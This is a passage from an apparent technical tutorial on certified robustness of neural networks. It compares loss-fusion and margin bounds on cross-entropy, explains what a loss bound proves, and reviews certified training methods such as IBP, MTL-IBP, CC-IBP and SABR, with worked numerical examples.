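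In practice the two methods use different intervals. Loss fusion takes the intervals for its chords from IBP, because tight ones would need one backward function per margin, which would cancel the saving. The margin method gets its margins from the backward pass. The fused bound can therefore be the looser of the two, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

For example, suppose the backward pass gives the bounds [−2, 0] for both differences, but IBP gives only [−2.5, 0.5]. The table compares two cases. In the first, the differences are always equal, so both margins are smallest at the same input. In the second, the differences add up to −2.

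| Loss bound | Differences equal | Differences add up to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| True worst loss | 1.099 | 0.759 |
| Margin bound, IBP intervals | 1.458 | 1.458 |
| Margin bound, backward pass | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Fused, chords on IBP intervals | 1.328 | 1.005 |
| Fused, chords on [−2, 0] | 1.099 | 0.759 |

With IBP intervals, the fused bound is worse than the backward margins in the first case and better in the second. A verifier with enough compute for both can use the smaller bound.

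The error from the chords does not grow with the number of classes. If every difference has an interval of width at most w, then for any K

log C − log S ≤ log s − 1 + 1/s, with s = (e^w − 1)/w.

This is close to w²/8 for narrow intervals and equals 0.474 for w = 2. The margin bound can exceed the true worst loss by almost the full width w. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, every difference lies in [−2, 0], and only one wrong class at a time can reach 0 while the rest stay at −2. The true worst loss is then 4.920, while the margin bound is log 1000 = 6.908. The fused bound is exact here because the chords meet the exponentials at both ends.

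### What a loss bound proves

If the cross-entropy loss is at most B for every allowed perturbation, then p_y, the probability of the correct class, is always at least e^{−B}. If B is below log 2 ≈ 0.693, p_y stays above one half, so the prediction is always correct.

A loss bound above log 2 does not prove the prediction wrong. In the example the bound is 1.099, yet no margin is ever negative. The worst point is a three-way tie, which Wong and Kolter count as certified because their condition requires only non-negative margins. If both margins were at least 0.3, class 1 would always win outright, but the loss bound would be 0.909, still above log 2.

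If all the certified margins are non-negative, the margin bound is at most log K, which is 2.303 for ten classes. A margin bound above log K means that at least one certified margin is negative. Even then the network may be robust, because the certified margin may be loose. A fused bound above log K doesn't even imply a negative certified margin, since chord error alone can cause it, as with the 1.328 in the table. Only a perturbed input that the network misclassifies proves that the network is not robust.

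For this reason, researchers compute certified rates from the margins and use the loss bound mainly for training. The average loss bound B̄ over a test set still limits the number of failures. An input with a bound below log 2 is classified correctly, because the correct class has probability above 1/2. Since no bound is negative, at most a share B̄/log 2 of the inputs can have a bound of log 2 or more. An average of 0.1, for instance, guarantees correct predictions on at least 85.5 per cent of the inputs.

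### Training on a loss bound

Robust training tries to minimise the worst loss around each training example. Computing that loss exactly takes too much computation, so methods approximate it with a lower or upper bound. Adversarial training uses a lower bound, the loss at the worst input that an attack finds. It produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. Certified training uses an upper bound.

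Wong and Kolter trained a small convolutional network for MNIST with their margin bound, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. At most 5.82 per cent of test images could be misclassified under any such change, and the strongest attack they tried produced an error of 4.11 per cent. On unperturbed images, the error was 1.80 per cent, compared with 1.07 per cent after ordinary training. The same verifier certified no images for the ordinarily trained network. Training on the bound also tightens it, because few ReLUs are left with inputs that can change sign, and the relaxation is exact for the others. Training with the bound took 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

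Loss fusion extended backward bounds to datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Xu and colleagues reduced the certified error of CNN-7 from 69.6 per cent with IBP training to 66.6 per cent. On a downscaled ImageNet with 1,000 classes and perturbations of up to 1/255, the certified error was 91.3 per cent, and the network misclassified 83.8 per cent of unperturbed images.

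During this training, the weight on the fused bound fell to zero as the perturbation size rose to its final value, and the last 1,100 of the 2,000 CIFAR-10 epochs used IBP alone. The test figures also come from IBP. The improvement therefore reflects a better start to training and does not measure how tight the fused bound is on the finished network.

The same paper describes training a one-layer transformer to label film reviews as positive or negative when an attacker can replace up to six words with synonyms. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 82.0 per cent, and the verifier could prove 38.7 per cent of its predictions correct under attack. Training with the backward bounds lowered accuracy to 78.5 per cent but raised the provable share to 77.4 per cent. IBP training alone reached 76.6 per cent.

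### Mixing the bound with an attack

Tighter bounds do not reliably train better networks. De Palma (2026) reports in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the loosest relaxation, IBP, has worked best as a training loss, and attributes this to IBP being smoother and more continuous than tighter relaxations. Networks trained purely on the IBP loss are easy to verify but lose much of their accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

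Current methods therefore combine the IBP bound with an attack:

- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses, α times the IBP loss bound plus 1 − α times the loss at the attack.
- CC-IBP averages the margins in the same proportions and then computes the loss once.
- SABR runs IBP on a smaller box around the input that an attack found, inside the allowed region.

Because the loss is convex, CC-IBP never gives a larger value than MTL-IBP for the same α. In the worked example, if the attack gets no further than the midpoint, where the loss is 0.551, and α is one half, MTL-IBP gives 0.825 and CC-IBP gives 0.794. Neither value is an upper bound, because the true worst loss is 1.099. SABR's loss is not an upper bound either, because its box omits some allowed inputs. The guarantee has to come after training, usually from a verifier that uses branch and bound.

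Published comparisons of these methods depend heavily on tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for each method's best settings, keeping those where neither ordinary nor certified accuracy could improve without the other falling. Many of these settings beat the published results for the same method, so part of the reported progress came from comparisons with under-tuned methods. They conclude that recent advances are much smaller than earlier papers claimed, especially for larger perturbations. No method was best throughout, though SABR generally led where ordinary accuracy was high and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified results.

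De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy with a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture. The student minimises the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for the distance between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. The penalty uses the same mixture of attack and IBP intervals as the loss, so it too accounts for perturbed inputs. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs on image benchmarks for ReLU networks, and students that far exceed their teachers in certified robustness. He adds that the accuracy of certified networks on unperturbed inputs remains far from ideal.

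### Bounding the loss over a range of weights

A verifier can also hold the input fixed and let the weights vary. Xu and colleagues used this to train networks whose loss provably changes little when the weights move. They measured flatness by the gap between the loss at the certified margins and the ordinary loss, allowing each layer's weights to move by up to 1 per cent of their norm. On a tenth of the MNIST training data, with a tenth of those examples in each batch, minimising the bound reduced this gap from 3.45 to 1.12. Test accuracy also tended to improve, but they caution that side effects of the new objective may explain this.

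*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies a similar idea to changes in the training data. It starts from a box containing all the weights that training could have produced if up to k training examples had been different. IBP then gives an interval for the loss at a test input, and the width of this interval bounds how much changing those k examples could have changed the loss.

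When the weights vary, every training example shares the same perturbation, so adding up separate worst cases overstates the total loss. Loss fusion extends to this case with one more step. The logarithm lies below its tangent, so for any positive number s_i,

log S_i ≤ log s_i + S_i/s_i − 1,

where S_i is the sum of exponentials for example i. Replacing the exponentials in S_i with chords makes the right-hand side affine in the scores, and the verifier can add up these expressions and bound the total in one backward pass.

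Suppose two examples have two classes each, and their margins are t and −t for the same t in [−0.5, 0.5]. The separate worst-case losses add up to 1.948, but the true worst-case total is 1.448. Setting both s_i to 2.128, the value of the chord bound at t = 0, gives a fused total of 1.510.
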